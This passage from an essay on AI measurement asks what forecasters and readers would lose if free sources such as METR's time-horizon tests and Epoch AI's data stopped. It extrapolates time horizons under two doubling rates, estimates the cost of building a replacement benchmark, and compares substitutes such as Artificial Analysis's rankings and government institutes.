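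People also need measurements to find out whether a forecast was right. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists questions used to test AI forecasters, such as whether the government will report at least 2,000 measles cases or how much leftover corn it will predict. Nobody could score the answers without the government's figures. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests whether language models can estimate current economic figures before the government publishes them, and nobody could score those estimates without the published figures either.

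The effect of losing a measurement grows with time. Suppose METR stopped when the best model had a time horizon of 40 hours, and afterwards the doubling time could be anything from 3.6 months, the recent rate, to seven months, the older one. A forecaster could calculate the range of possible values:

time horizon = 40 × 2^(months since last measurement / doubling time)

| Months since last measurement | If it doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 3.6 months |
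|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 hours | 71 hours |
| 6 | 72 hours | 127 hours |
| 12 | 131 hours | 403 hours |

The highest value is about a third above the lowest after three months, and three times the lowest after a year. An AI forecaster could narrow the range by reading users' reports and company announcements, but however capable it was, it couldn't calculate the answer from old data.

### What a new measurement would cost

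AI can make some measurements cheaper. An AI agent could read building permits or count the fans on a cooling tower, and METR's code for running its tests is already public. Timing human experts is harder to automate. As an invented example, suppose a new organisation wanted 100 tasks that each take an expert a 40-hour week. If it paid three experts $100 an hour to attempt each one, their wages would come to

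100 × 3 × 40 × $100 = $1.2 million.

The cost rises as AI improves, because the tasks have to get longer. If time horizons grow tenfold in a year, as they would at the recent rate, a comparable test would then cost $12 million. The organisation could save money by estimating how long tasks take, as METR does for some of its own, but its results would be less reliable.

Some measurements also depend on access to AI companies' private data. Anthropic let METR see such data, and a new organisation would have to earn the same trust. A fund might get similar access when it invests, but it would have no reason to publish what it learned.

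### Who else would publish for free

Companies sometimes give data away as advertising. Revelio argued in 2025 that private firms with commercial motives can still produce data that "functions as a public good" (HR Dive). The chip analysts who now sell detailed forecasts might likewise release a few headline numbers if Epoch AI's free ones disappeared. Readers would get the totals but probably not the spreadsheets behind them, so the totals would be harder to check.

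Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, already tests new models and publishes rankings, which could replace much of what the ECI offers to someone choosing between current models. Stanford's AI Index is free and widely read, but it comes out once a year and has drawn on Epoch AI's data. Our World in Data and the *International AI Safety Report* have also drawn on that data. If Epoch AI closed, some of these apparent substitutes would lose one of their sources.

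Government institutes in Britain and the United States can test models before release, which most private groups can't, but they may keep the results private. Government shutdowns also caused the gaps in crop and jobs data, so a government institute isn't necessarily a more reliable publisher than a nonprofit.

| Free data | Most likely free substitute | What readers would lose |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Artificial Analysis's rankings | Comparisons with much older models |
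| Time horizons | Some results from government institutes | One consistent series over several years |
| Chip and data centre estimates | Headline figures from paid analysts | The full data and a method they can check |
| Forecasts | AI forecasters | A forecast that many people have seen and discussed |

Readers would probably notice the loss of the ECI least, because Artificial Analysis already tests the same models. Time horizons would take longest to replace. A new group would need money, experts and months of work to get a first result, then results from several more models to establish a trend. METR could shorten that delay considerably by handing over its private tasks and its records of how long people took to do them.
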